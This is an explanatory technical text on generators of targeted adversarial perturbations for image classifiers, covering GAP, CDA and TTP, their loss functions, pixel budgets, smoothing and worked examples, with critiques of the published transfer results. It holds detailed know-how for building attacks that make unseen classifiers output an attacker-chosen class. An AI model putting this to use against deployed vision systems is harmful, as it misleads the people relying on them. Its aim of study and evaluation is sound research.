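# Targeted perturbation generators trained to match a target class's feature distribution

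## Targeted attacks on models the attacker cannot see

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Small changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make it assign the wrong class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. A perturbation generator is a second neural network that takes any picture and returns a slightly altered copy. In the targeted version, the attacker picks one class before training, such as "fire truck", and trains the generator until a classifier assigns the altered copies to that class, whatever the originals show.

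The hard part is getting the same result from a classifier the attacker has never had access to. Two early generators, GAP (2018) and CDA (2019), learned from the decisions of one known classifier. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) proposed TTP, which instead trains its generator to make the known classifier's outputs on altered pictures resemble its outputs on real pictures of the chosen class.

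### The pixel budget and the attacker's knowledge

A digital picture stores three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any of these numbers. With the usual ε of 16, a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. Papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1 write the same limit as 16/255. To enforce the limit, an attack clips each proposed value v to min(x + ε, max(v, x − ε)), where x is the original value, and then clips the result to between 0 and 255. The attacker can change every number in the picture by ε at once, which is 150,528 numbers for a 224 × 224 picture.

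An untargeted attack succeeds when the model assigns the altered picture to any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model assigns it to the class the attacker chose. Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, where 999 classes count as success for an untargeted attack and one counts for a targeted attack. The untargeted attacker can also settle for whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Naseer and colleagues point out that changing a model's prediction from cat to dog is easier than changing it from cat to aeroplane.

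The attacker has a surrogate, a classifier whose weights are available, and can use it to compute gradients, which measure how much each output would change if a given pixel changed. Naseer and colleagues call the surrogate a "discriminator", although it stays frozen and is not trained to distinguish altered pictures from real ones, as a discriminator usually is. The attacker also has pictures to train the generator on and, for TTP, real pictures of the target class. The attacker has no access to the unseen model's weights or outputs. This is stricter than "black-box" sometimes implies. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of over a hundred attacks, classifies as black-box some attacks that query the unseen model and adjust to its outputs. It calls attacks that make no queries transfer-based.

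Even so, the attacker usually has an advantage that the definition does not mention, because in the standard tests the surrogate and the unseen model share ImageNet's list of classes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested attacks without this advantage by submitting altered pictures to Clarifai.com, a commercial service with its own labels and undisclosed training data. Of the targeted pictures made on a single surrogate, 57% received labels irrelevant to their true content, but only 2% received labels close to the target. The researchers judged closeness by eye, so these figures are rough.

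### Scores, probabilities and two ways to compare them

For each picture a supervised classifier returns one number per class, the class scores or logits, and the highest score decides the class. The softmax function turns scores z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

σ(z)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A self-supervised model learns from pictures without labels and returns an embedding, a vector that describes the picture, rather than a score for each class. Softmax can still be computed on an embedding, but the resulting "probabilities" don't correspond to any classes.

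Cross-entropy is the standard loss for pushing a picture toward a class. When the desired answer is a single class t, it reduces to −log pₜ, where pₜ is the softmax probability of t. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole sets of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

Take an invented classifier with three classes, wolf, dog and truck, and let wolf be the target. On a real photograph of a wolf it returns scores of 2.64, 1.61 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Two altered pictures, A and B, both reach a wolf probability of 0.60 but differ in what is left over. With natural logarithms:

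| Picture | Wolf | Dog | Truck | Cross-entropy to "wolf" | KL(picture‖real wolf) | KL(real wolf‖picture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wolf | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.511 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.511 | 0.353 | 0.247 |

For B, the first KL value is 0.60·ln(0.60/0.70) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.25) + 0.30·ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 0.353. A and B have the same cross-entropy because it depends only on the wolf probability. B's KL divergence from the real wolf is about eleven times A's, since the classifier assigns the real wolf a dog probability of 0.25 and a truck probability of only 0.05. Cross-entropy also keeps falling as the wolf probability rises past 0.70 toward 1, so an altered picture can have a lower loss than the real photograph. The two KL columns differ because KL divergence is not symmetric.

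### One picture at a time, or one network for all of them

An iterative attack optimises the pixels of a single picture. It starts from the original, computes the gradient of the loss J on the surrogate, moves every pixel value a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss, clips to the budget and repeats:

x′ᵢ₊₁ = clip(x′ᵢ − α · sign(∇J(x′ᵢ, t)))

Wang and colleagues use steps of 1.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, with 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The number of iterations matters when reading older results, because Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that earlier work had typically stopped targeted attacks after 20 iterations or fewer, long before their success on other models levelled off. They also traced part of the difficulty to the cross-entropy loss. Its derivative with respect to the target score is pₜ − 1, which is −0.40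 at a probability of 0.60 and −0.01 at 0.99, so the gradient almost vanishes once the surrogate puts nearly all its probability on the target class. Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the raw target score, whose derivative stays at −1.

A generator-based attack optimises the weights of a generator instead of the pixels of each picture. During training, a batch of pictures passes through the generator, the clipping step and the frozen surrogate, and the gradient of the loss runs back through the surrogate to update the generator's weights. After training, the attacker can discard the surrogate, and perturbing a new picture takes one forward pass through the generator. The 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set therefore need 50,000 passes, while an iterative attack with 300 steps would need 15 million forward and backward passes. However, the attacker must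 do a separate training run for every target class.

Naseer and colleagues argue that generators have an advantage besides speed. They say an iterative attack works from the surrogate's scores for one picture, so it doesn't account for what the target class generally looks like, whereas a generator's weights have to work for thousands of pictures. This is plausible but not settled. Zhao and colleagues report, in a revision of their paper that includes TTP, that iterative attacks with enough steps can outperform TTP without any training.

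### Counting successes

The targeted success rate is the fraction of altered pictures that a model assigns to t. It is called the white-box rate when measured on the surrogate and the transfer rate when measured on an unseen model. A high white-box rate means little more than that the optimisation worked.

Papers calculate the transfer rate with different denominators. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 pictures, 800 succeed on the surrogate, and 200 of those 800, and no others, also succeed on the unseen model. The transfer rate is 20% of all the pictures, or 25% of those that succeeded on the surrogate. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) uses the second rate, as does *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), on the ground that the first mixes up how well perturbations transfer with how well the attack worked on the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues divide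 by all altered pictures, excluding those that really show the target class, and average over several target classes. Their rate seems more useful for judging a threat, since it measures how often an altered picture does what the attacker wants. The two rates are nearly equal when the attack's success rate on the surrogate is close to 100%.

A targeted test also guards against misreading untargeted results. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a budget of 16 is large enough to damage a picture's content, so many models can fail on it without sharing any particular weakness. Damage alone is unlikely to make a model assign a picture to one specific class out of 1,000. Liu and colleagues checked this with random noise, and none of their five models assigned any noisy picture to its target class. The budget still strongly affects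 targeted attacks. At 4 instead of 16, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found transfer rates of nearly 0% for most of the targeted attacks they tried.

### Why errors transfer, and why the chosen one seldom does

A perturbation computed on one network can also affect another. The best-known explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argues that images contain faint patterns that predict the class, although people cannot make sense of them and small changes can reverse them. Networks trained separately on similar data learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that changes these patterns affects all of those networks.

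In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, used an ordinary classifier to perturb each picture toward a randomly drawn class, and relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, almost every new label is wrong. A new network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. In a related test of five network architectures, adversarial examples from the original classifier transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from such a mislabelled set. Five architectures is a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

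The target class mostly does not carry over from one network to another, even though networks share so much. Liu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that five classifiers all got right, and attacked each classifier in turn with an iterative method. The untargeted pictures cut accuracy on the other four models to between 5% and 39%. The targeted ones reached their class every time on the surrogate, but only 0% to 4% of the time on the other models. The average distortion was about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than the usual limit today. Five years later, Naseer and colleagues found the same pattern. A standard iterative attack with VGG19 as its surrogate hit the target on 95.67% of pictures on VGG19, but on only 0.31% on DenseNet121, another common architecture.

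Liu and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation of why targeted attacks transfer poorly between models. They took one photograph and plotted the class that each of five models assigned to images in a two-dimensional slice of image space around it. The region classified correctly had nearly the same outline in all five models. Outside that region, the wrong classes were arranged differently in each model, and no model's slice contained more than 21 of the 1,000 classes. A perturbation that moves the image out of the correct region in one model will therefore tend to do so in the others, but the resulting wrong class depends on the model. The researchers also found that the directions in which the models' outputs change fastest were almost at right angles to each other. This seems hard to reconcile with the models sharing patterns, though a gradient gives only the steepest direction at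 one point and a network can respond to many others. A slice around a single photograph is more an illustration than a measurement, and Liu and colleagues claim only a partial explanation.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a study of speech recognition, hypothesizes more generally that the more exactly an attacker specifies the output, the worse the attack transfers. Forcing a particular five-word transcription requires one output out of roughly 10²⁶. Forcing one class out of 1,000 is much less demanding, but still far more demanding than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong class.

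The near-zero figures depend heavily on the pair of models and the details of the attack. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), an iterative cross-entropy attack computed on ResNet50 made DenseNet121 predict the target class on 44.9% of pictures, VGG16 on 30.5% and Inception-v3 on 3.9%. The same attack computed on DenseNet121 succeeded against ResNet50 on 19.0%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet models, had already found pairs where transfer worked better in one direction than the other, and VGG networks were clearly the best surrogates. By 2026, attacks differed enormously in how well they transferred. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, two iterative attacks both scored 100% on their ResNet-50 surrogate, but one transferred to VGG-16 on 6.2% of pictures and the other on 80.5%.

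Targeted attacks transfer better when they are optimised against several surrogates at once. When Liu and colleagues optimised each picture against four of their models, the fifth assigned it to the target class between 11% and 46% of the time, depending on which model they held out, though the average distortion also rose to about 30. A perturbation that has to work on four models can rely less on the peculiarities of any one.

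Naseer and colleagues argue instead that earlier attacks transfer poorly because they rely on the surrogate's particular class boundaries. Their remedy is to match the distribution of real target-class images in the surrogate's outputs. The explanation fits the geometry well, but the remedy is uncertain because those outputs come from the same single surrogate and could be just as peculiar to it.

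## 2018 to 2019: generators trained on the classifier's decision

GAP and CDA, the two generators that TTP was meant to improve on, share most of its design and differ from it mainly in the loss.

### GAP: a network that draws the perturbation

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, by Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, introduced GAP in 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2018. GAP's generator takes a picture and returns an array of numbers of the same size. The first layers shrink the picture to a coarser grid, a chain of residual blocks processes it, with each block adding a correction to its own input, and the last layers enlarge the result to full size. The design came from style transfer networks, which repaint a photograph in the style of a given artwork. CDA and TTP kept this architecture, so a difference in their results is unlikely to come from a more capable generator.

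In each training step, the generator turns a picture x into a raw perturbation f(x). GAP brings it within the budget by multiplying it by

min(1, ε / ‖f(x)‖∞)

where ‖f(x)‖∞ is the largest absolute value in f(x). Suppose the budget is 10 and the largest value is 40. GAP then multiplies everything by 0.25, and a value of 8 elsewhere in the perturbation shrinks to 2. In CDA and TTP the generator outputs a whole picture, which the method clips. Clipping would cut the change of 40 to 10 and leave the change of 8 alone, so a single extreme value does less damage to the rest. A third approach appeared at about the same time in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), which put a penalty on the perturbation's size into the loss itself.

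GAP adds the scaled perturbation to the picture, clips the sum to valid pixel values and passes it to the frozen surrogate. If pₜ is the surrogate's probability for the target class, the generator minimises

L = log(−log pₜ)

This is the logarithm of the cross-entropy. Poursaeed and colleagues chose the logarithm because it gave good results. It may work well because its gradient stays large as the target probability pₜ approaches 1. For a single picture, the derivative with respect to the target score is (pₜ − 1)/(−log pₜ), which is −0.78 at a probability of 0.60 and about −1 at 0.99, where the gradient of plain cross-entropy is almost zero. If the training code averages the cross-entropy over a batch before taking the logarithm, the gradients of all the pictures are divided by the same number, so pictures that have already reached the target still contribute little.

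GAP trains its generator without a discriminator, unlike the similarly named generative adversarial networks, which train the two against each other. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminative loss to the one above and got worse results.

### One pattern for every picture, or a new one for each

GAP has two versions. In the universal version, the generator's input is a fixed array of random numbers, so it outputs a single pattern that the attacker adds to every picture. Once training ends, the attacker no longer needs the generator. In the image-dependent version, the generator takes a picture as input and produces a perturbation for that picture. CDA and TTP follow the image-dependent version.

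A single faint pattern can push thousands of unrelated photographs into the same class. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images*, Zhang (2020) examined this by treating a network's class scores as a vector and measuring how strongly the vectors for a picture and for a perturbation correlate. On this account, a universal perturbation contains dominant features and the picture acts like noise. This would also explain why an image-dependent generator might produce much the same pattern for every picture, although Poursaeed and colleagues saw traces of both the target class and the input picture in their image-dependent perturbations.

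Image-dependent perturbations reached the target class much more often than universal ones. With a budget of 10 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, universal perturbations succeeded on 52.0% of ImageNet's validation images and image-dependent ones on 89.1%, averaged over ten randomly chosen targets. The rate rose from 63.6% to 95.0% for the target "knot" and from 62.2% to 90.6% for "teapot". An image-dependent perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds to generate. The same method also worked on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

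However, all of these targeted figures are white-box rates. Poursaeed and colleagues tested transfer only for untargeted universal patterns, and under a different size limit that allows an average change of about 5 per number in a 224 × 224 picture. Patterns trained on VGG-16 changed the prediction of its close relative VGG-19 on 89.6% of pictures and that of ResNet-152 on 52.2%. Patterns trained on ResNet-152 changed VGG-16's prediction on 31.9%. Training on both VGG networks at once raised the rate on ResNet-152 only slightly, to 54.1%.

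### CDA: scoring the altered picture against the clean one

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) wanted a generator that would work even if the attacker had no pictures resembling the unseen model's training data. They trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, as well as on ImageNet, and tested them on ImageNet photographs. The training pictures need no labels, because the surrogate's prediction on the clean picture serves as the label.

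They also changed the loss. Let a be the surrogate's scores for the clean picture, a′ its scores for the altered one, and o the class it assigns to the clean picture. An ordinary untargeted generator maximises the cross-entropy between a′ and o. CDA's relativistic cross-entropy applies softmax to the change in scores instead:

RCE(a′, a, o) = −log [exp(a′ₒ − aₒ) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ)]

The generator maximises this value, which grows as the original class's score falls relative to the other classes. The researchers argue that a loss based on change depends less on the kind of picture in the training set, so a generator trained on paintings can also work on photographs.

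For targeted attacks the paper gives a different formula. The generator minimises

CE(a′, t) + CE(a, o)

where CE is ordinary cross-entropy. The second term depends only on the clean picture and the frozen surrogate, so nothing the generator does can change it and its gradient is zero. What remains is plain cross-entropy toward the target, or GAP's loss without the outer logarithm. In their 2021 comparison, though, Naseer and colleagues describe CDA as learning the target class through relativistic cross-entropy. The natural targeted version would minimise RCE(a′, a, t), with the target t in place of o. The two papers leave it unclear which loss produced the targeted CDA results.

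The invented classifier with the classes wolf, dog and truck shows how much the choice matters. The clean picture is now a truck and the target is again wolf:

| | Wolf (target) | Dog | Truck (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scores a | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Altered scores a′ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Change a′ − a | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Softmax of a′ | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Softmax of the change | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

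With natural logarithms, the losses for this one picture are:

| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| GAP, targeted | ln(−ln 0.576) | −0.595 |
| CDA, targeted, as printed | −ln 0.576 − ln 0.844 | 0.721 |
| Relativistic, targeted | −ln 0.867 | 0.143 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, untargeted | −ln 0.212 | 1.551 |
| CDA, untargeted | −ln 0.016 | 4.143 |

The figure 0.844 is the surrogate's probability of "truck" for the clean picture. It contributes 0.170 to the printed CDA loss, and changing the generator does not affect that amount.

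*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* attributes the relativistic loss's advantage to larger gradients, and the example is consistent with this for untargeted attacks. Before the scores have moved, the derivative of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the truck score is only 0.844 − 1 = −0.156, because the surrogate is confident in the truck class. The relativistic loss depends on the changes in the three scores, which are all still zero, so its derivative is 1/3 − 1 = −0.667. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be −0.999.

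In a targeted attack, by contrast, the clean picture's wolf probability is only 0.042, so ordinary cross-entropy already has a derivative of −0.958 with respect to the wolf score. At the altered scores in the table, the derivative is −0.424 for cross-entropy and −0.133 for the targeted relativistic loss. The argument for larger gradients therefore doesn't obviously carry over to targeted attacks.

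### What the CDA experiments found

Every result in the CDA paper is untargeted and measured by the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose predicted class changes. The cleanest test of the loss used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, paintings as training pictures and a perturbation budget of 10. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with relativistic cross-entropy raised the fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet121, with similar gains on two other models.

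The paper also reports a much larger advantage over GAP, for example 99.6% against 80.8% on VGG-16 when VGG-16 is also the surrogate. The GAP figures are identical to those in the original GAP paper, so the researchers probably copied them without retraining GAP. CDA also enforces the budget differently from GAP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Training generators on unrelated pictures reduced their success surprisingly little. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, generators trained on ImageNet fooled VGG-16 on 95.4% of photographs, compared with 88.9% for comics and 87.0% for paintings. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the unseen model, training on comics gave a higher fooling rate than training on ImageNet, 58.2% against 52.6%. In these tests, however, the surrogate was still an ImageNet classifier, so the generator could learn about photographs through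 it.

A harder test removed that help by using ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. The researchers compared its generators with random noise of the same size:

| Budget | Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| 10 | Trained on X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| 10 | Trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
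| 32 | Random noise | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
| 32 | Trained on X-rays | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| 32 | Trained on comics | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The rates of about 88% and 72% in the paper's conclusion were measured at a perturbation budget of 32, where noise alone changes roughly half the predictions. At a budget of 10, the X-ray generator beats noise by less than four points on two of the three models. Some of the attack's effect transfers from a pneumonia detector to an ImageNet classifier, but much less than a reader would infer from those rates.

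With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, CDA's generator trained on paintings fooled Inception-v4 on 99.7% of images, compared with 75.2% for the strongest iterative attack in the comparison. Longer training improved transfer to ordinary models but reduced transfer to adversarially trained ones, though lightly blurring the generator's output helped against the latter.

### The 2021 diagnosis

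Neither paper had shown that a generator could make an unseen model choose a particular class. Naseer and four colleagues tested this in 2021; four of the five had also written the CDA paper. They found that GAP and CDA reached the target more often than standard iterative attacks but less often than TTP. They blamed the cross-entropy loss, which falls whenever an altered picture moves further onto the target side of the surrogate's class boundary, whether or not other models would also associate the change with the target class. They also argued that what a classifier has learned about a class does not fully represent the pictures in it, so a generator guided only by the classifier's decision gets incomplete information about its target. Training on the decision also requires a surrogate trained on labelled pictures, with the target class among its outputs.

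*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, by Nathan Inkawhich and colleagues, had already used the surrogate's features at a chosen layer instead of its final decision. They trained a small network to estimate the probability that those features came from a picture of the target class. They adjusted the pixels of each picture to raise that probability, and in the best version also to move the features away from their original values. In a test with random targets among all 1,000 classes and a budget of 16, attacks made on DenseNet121 caused ResNet-50 to predict the target class for 30.9% of pictures, compared with 2.2% for an iterative attack on the surrogate's final output. Layers in the middle of the network worked best.

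This supports the criticism of relying on the final decision, but it doesn't clearly favour TTP's remedy. With a supervised surrogate, TTP still uses the last layer, which Inkawhich and colleagues found less useful than the middle ones. Their small networks also learn their own boundaries between the target class and everything else. Their attack optimised each picture separately, so it doesn't show what a generator would gain from the same signal. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the attack averaged only 2.3%, so features from inside a network can be just as hard to transfer.

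Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators only on the surrogate's decision, yet the perturbations contained visible patterns resembling the target class. This is some evidence against the diagnosis, because a generator that had learned only where one network's boundary lies would be unlikely to produce such patterns. However, other networks may not respond to the resemblance that people see.

Differences between the models may affect transfer as much as the loss does. On TTP's project page, Naseer and colleagues report that targeted perturbations made on ResNet-152 transfer better to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 is the weaker model. They see this pattern in both iterative and generative attacks and attribute it to the difference between the surrogate model and the unseen one. If so, changing the loss can solve only part of the transfer problem.

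The diagnosis is also hard to test in isolation. Matching real target pictures gives the generator information that GAP and CDA did not have, so a better transfer rate could come from that information rather than from avoiding the boundary. Matching also doesn't really avoid the boundary, because the surrogate assigns most real pictures of the target class to that class, and an altered picture with similar scores has crossed the same boundary. The question came up again in 2023 with two generators, TTAA and M3D.

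## 2021: matching the outputs of real target-class images

TTP's loss compares the surrogate's output on an altered image with its output on a real photograph of the target class, whereas the earlier generators, GAP and CDA, compare the output on the altered image with a class label. The formula is narrower than Naseer and colleagues' description of it as moving the distribution of altered images toward the distribution of target images. With a supervised surrogate, it is also closer to cross-entropy than their description suggests.

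### One training step

Naseer and colleagues train the generator to alter source images, which are 50,000 random photographs from ImageNet's training set. The target images are 1,300 photographs of the target class from the same training set. When a class has fewer than 1,300 photographs, the released training script, *train.py*, keeps at most the first 1,000.

One training step then goes as follows:

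1. Draw a random batch of source images and, separately, a random batch of target images. The script's default is 20 of each.
2. Pass the source images through the generator, which returns a whole new image for each one. At this stage nothing limits how far the new image departs from the original.
3. Smooth each new image with a 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel, a slight blur.
4. Clip the result so that every value lies within ε of the source image and between 0 and 255.
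5. Pass the altered images and the untouched target images through the frozen surrogate, and apply softmax to both sets of outputs.
6. Compute the loss by comparing the first altered image's output with the first target image's output, the second with the second, and so on.
7. Send the gradient back through the surrogate, the clipping and the smoothing, and update the generator's weights.

The full method also applies these steps to randomly transformed copies of the source images and adds a loss on the similarities within a batch.

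Naseer and colleagues train the generator for 20 epochs (passes through the source images) in batches of 20, which comes to 50,000 steps. They use the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Each source image is paired with at most 20 target images, while each target image is used as a reference about 770 times.

The script's defaults differ from the paper's settings. The learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, the training budget is 10 instead of the 16 used in most of the tests, and the smoothing is off. These defaults don't show which settings produced the published results, but someone who runs the script without changing them will train a different generator from the one in the paper.

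### Smoothing before clipping

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula, where G(x) is the generator's raw output for source image x and W is the smoothing kernel:

x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(W ∗ G(x), x − ε)))

The smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of the 3 × 3 block around it. The script sets the kernel's width parameter σ to 1, which gives the centre a weight of 0.204, each direct neighbour 0.124 and each diagonal neighbour 0.075.

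Suppose a source value is 100, the budget is 16, and the generator outputs 180 at that position and 90 at all eight neighbours. Smoothing reduces the 180 to about 108, which is within the budget, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Without smoothing, clipping would have reduced the 180 to 116. If the generator outputs 180 across the whole block, smoothing changes nothing and clipping again gives 116. In this example, smoothing therefore roughly halves the effect of an isolated spike but does not weaken a change that extends over several pixels.

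The attacker smooths the image before clipping it. In the reverse order, a value of 100 surrounded by values of 200 would become about 180, far outside the budget. Clipping last keeps the result within the budget and the source image sharp, because the clipping limits come from the unblurred original.

Naseer and colleagues say the smoothing discourages redundant high-frequency patterns and helps the generator converge to a more meaningful solution. It probably also helps gradients reach the generator. Clipping replaces any value outside the budget with the limit, whatever the exact value was, so the gradient there is zero and, without smoothing, that value contributes nothing to the update. Smoothing lets each position that stays within the budget pass its gradient to nine of the generator's output values, some of which may be far outside the limits. Smoothing improved transfer in the paper's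 ablation, which added the method's components one at a time, but the ablation doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

### The two-way loss

Write p for the surrogate's softmaxed output on an altered image and q for its softmaxed output on the target image paired with it. For a batch of N pairs, the distribution-matching loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [KL(pᵢ‖qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ‖pᵢ)]

Naseer and colleagues add the two directions because KL divergence is not symmetric. The sum has a name of its own, the Jeffreys divergence, and Nielsen (2013), in *On the symmetrical Kullback-Leibler Jeffreys centroids*, writes it in a more compact form:

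J(p, q) = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Each class adds to the loss the difference between its two probabilities times the logarithm of their ratio. A class with a probability of 0.20 in one output and 0.02 in the other adds 0.41. A class with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.0000001 adds less than 0.00005, even though the ratio is ten times larger. With 1,000 classes, most of the loss usually comes from the target class, the classes the surrogate confuses with it, and any others to which the surrogate still assigns substantial probability for the altered image.

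### Where the loss is lowest

Naseer and colleagues don't work out which outputs would minimise this loss. The derivation here is not theirs, although it relies on standard results.

The generator receives the source image but not the target image that the loss will pair with it, so it can't tailor its output to that target. Over many random pairings, the best output p for a source image is the one with the lowest average loss against all M target outputs q₁, …, q_M. The two directions can be averaged separately.

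For KL(target‖altered), let a be the arithmetic mean of the target outputs, meaning the ordinary average of each class's probability. Then

average of KL(qᵢ‖p) = average of KL(qᵢ‖a) + KL(a‖p)

This is a case of the bias-variance decomposition in *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications* (2025), which holds for a family of divergences that includes KL. The first term on the right measures how widely the target outputs spread around their mean, and the generator cannot affect it. The second term is zero when p equals a.

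For KL(altered‖target), the relevant average is the normalised geometric mean g. To compute it, multiply the M probabilities of each class, take the M-th root, and divide by the total Z of these roots over all classes:

average of KL(p‖qᵢ) = KL(p‖g) − log Z

Again one term is fixed, and the other is zero when p equals g. Here g is the softmax of the target images' average class scores. One direction therefore pulls the altered image toward the average probabilities of the target class, and the other pulls it toward the average scores.

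Together, the two directions leave

KL(a‖p) + KL(p‖g) + a constant

Nielsen uses the same reduction to find the centre of a group of histograms. The minimum is unique and is a compromise between a and g, but it must be found numerically.

The pixel budget may prevent the generator from reaching this minimum for a given source image. Even then, the best reachable output is the one with the lowest KL(a‖p) + KL(p‖g), because the fixed terms are the same for every output.

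### A worked example

Suppose there are only two target images for the invented classifier from earlier, which has the classes wolf, dog and truck. The first is a clear photograph of a wolf, with an output of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The second shows a wolf beside a road, with an output of (0.70, 0.10, 0.20).

The arithmetic mean is (0.80, 0.09, 0.11). For the geometric mean, the square roots of the products are 0.7937, 0.0894 and 0.0632, which sum to 0.9464. Dividing by that sum gives about (0.839, 0.0945, 0.067). The two means differ most for the truck, because KL(altered‖target) rises steeply when an altered image has noticeable probability on a class whose probability is near zero for a target image. The 0.02 therefore counts for more than it does in an ordinary average.

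The table gives the average loss for several possible outputs, with natural logarithms. The last column is the ordinary cross-entropy toward "wolf".

| Output on the altered image | Average KL(target‖altered) | Average KL(altered‖target) | Two-way loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0496 | 0.0677 | 0.1173 | 0.2231 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0622 | 0.0551 | 0.1173 | 0.1759 |
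| Two-way minimum (0.8205, 0.0924, 0.0871) | 0.0526 | 0.0581 | 0.1107 | 0.1979 |
| Same as the first wolf | 0.1535 | 0.0811 | 0.2346 | 0.1054 |
| Same as the second wolf | 0.0811 | 0.1535 | 0.2346 | 0.3567 |
| Very confident (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.2266 | 0.1296 | 0.3562 | 0.0408 |

An altered image whose output exactly copies that of a real wolf has a loss of 0.2346, more than twice the minimum. A generator that reproduces the target class perfectly, giving half of its images the first wolf's output and half the second's, also has an average loss of 0.2346. A generator that gives every image the same output, (0.8205, 0.0924, 0.0871), has a lower loss of 0.1107. The loss therefore doesn't measure the distance between the generator's outputs and those of the real wolves, because the first generator would then score zero and the second would not.

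The confusion comes from two uses of the word "distribution". The surrogate's softmaxed output for one image is a distribution over classes, while the target images together form a distribution over images. TTP's loss compares pairs of class distributions and averages the results, which pulls every altered image toward the centre of the target class without reproducing the spread around it. With this loss alone, any differences that remain between altered images come from the source images. The loss on similarities within a batch may restore some of the spread.

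This doesn't make TTP a worse attack, because an attacker wants a model to recognise the target class, and a typical example of the class is a sensible thing to imitate. Matching the full spread would also mean imitating photographs that the surrogate misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The derivation matters mainly for explaining why TTP works, since "matching the target distribution" overstates what the loss does.

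### Cross-entropy with a softer label

KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy. For the direction from target to altered,

KL(q‖p) = −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ + Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ

The second sum depends only on the target image, so it has no effect on the generator. The first sum is cross-entropy with q as a soft label, which divides the probability among several classes. If q is one-hot, with probability 1 for the target class t and 0 for the rest, the second sum is zero and the first reduces to −log pₜ, the cross-entropy that GAP and CDA start from. One of the two directions in TTP's loss, averaged over the target images, is therefore ordinary cross-entropy with the label (1, 0, 0) replaced by (0.80, 0.09, 0.11).

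The replacement makes little difference early in training. The truck photograph in the earlier example starts with a wolf probability of 0.042, so the derivative with respect to the wolf score only changes from −0.958 to 0.042 − 0.80 = −0.758, and either value pushes the score up strongly. Later, the soft-label derivative reaches zero at a wolf probability of 0.80 and pushes the score back down above that, while ordinary cross-entropy keeps pushing the probability toward 1. This is why the very confident output has the lowest cross-entropy in the table and the highest two-way loss.

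KL(altered‖target) does less to bring the target class up at the start. Its derivative with respect to the score of class j is

pⱼ · [log(pⱼ / gⱼ) − KL(p‖g)]

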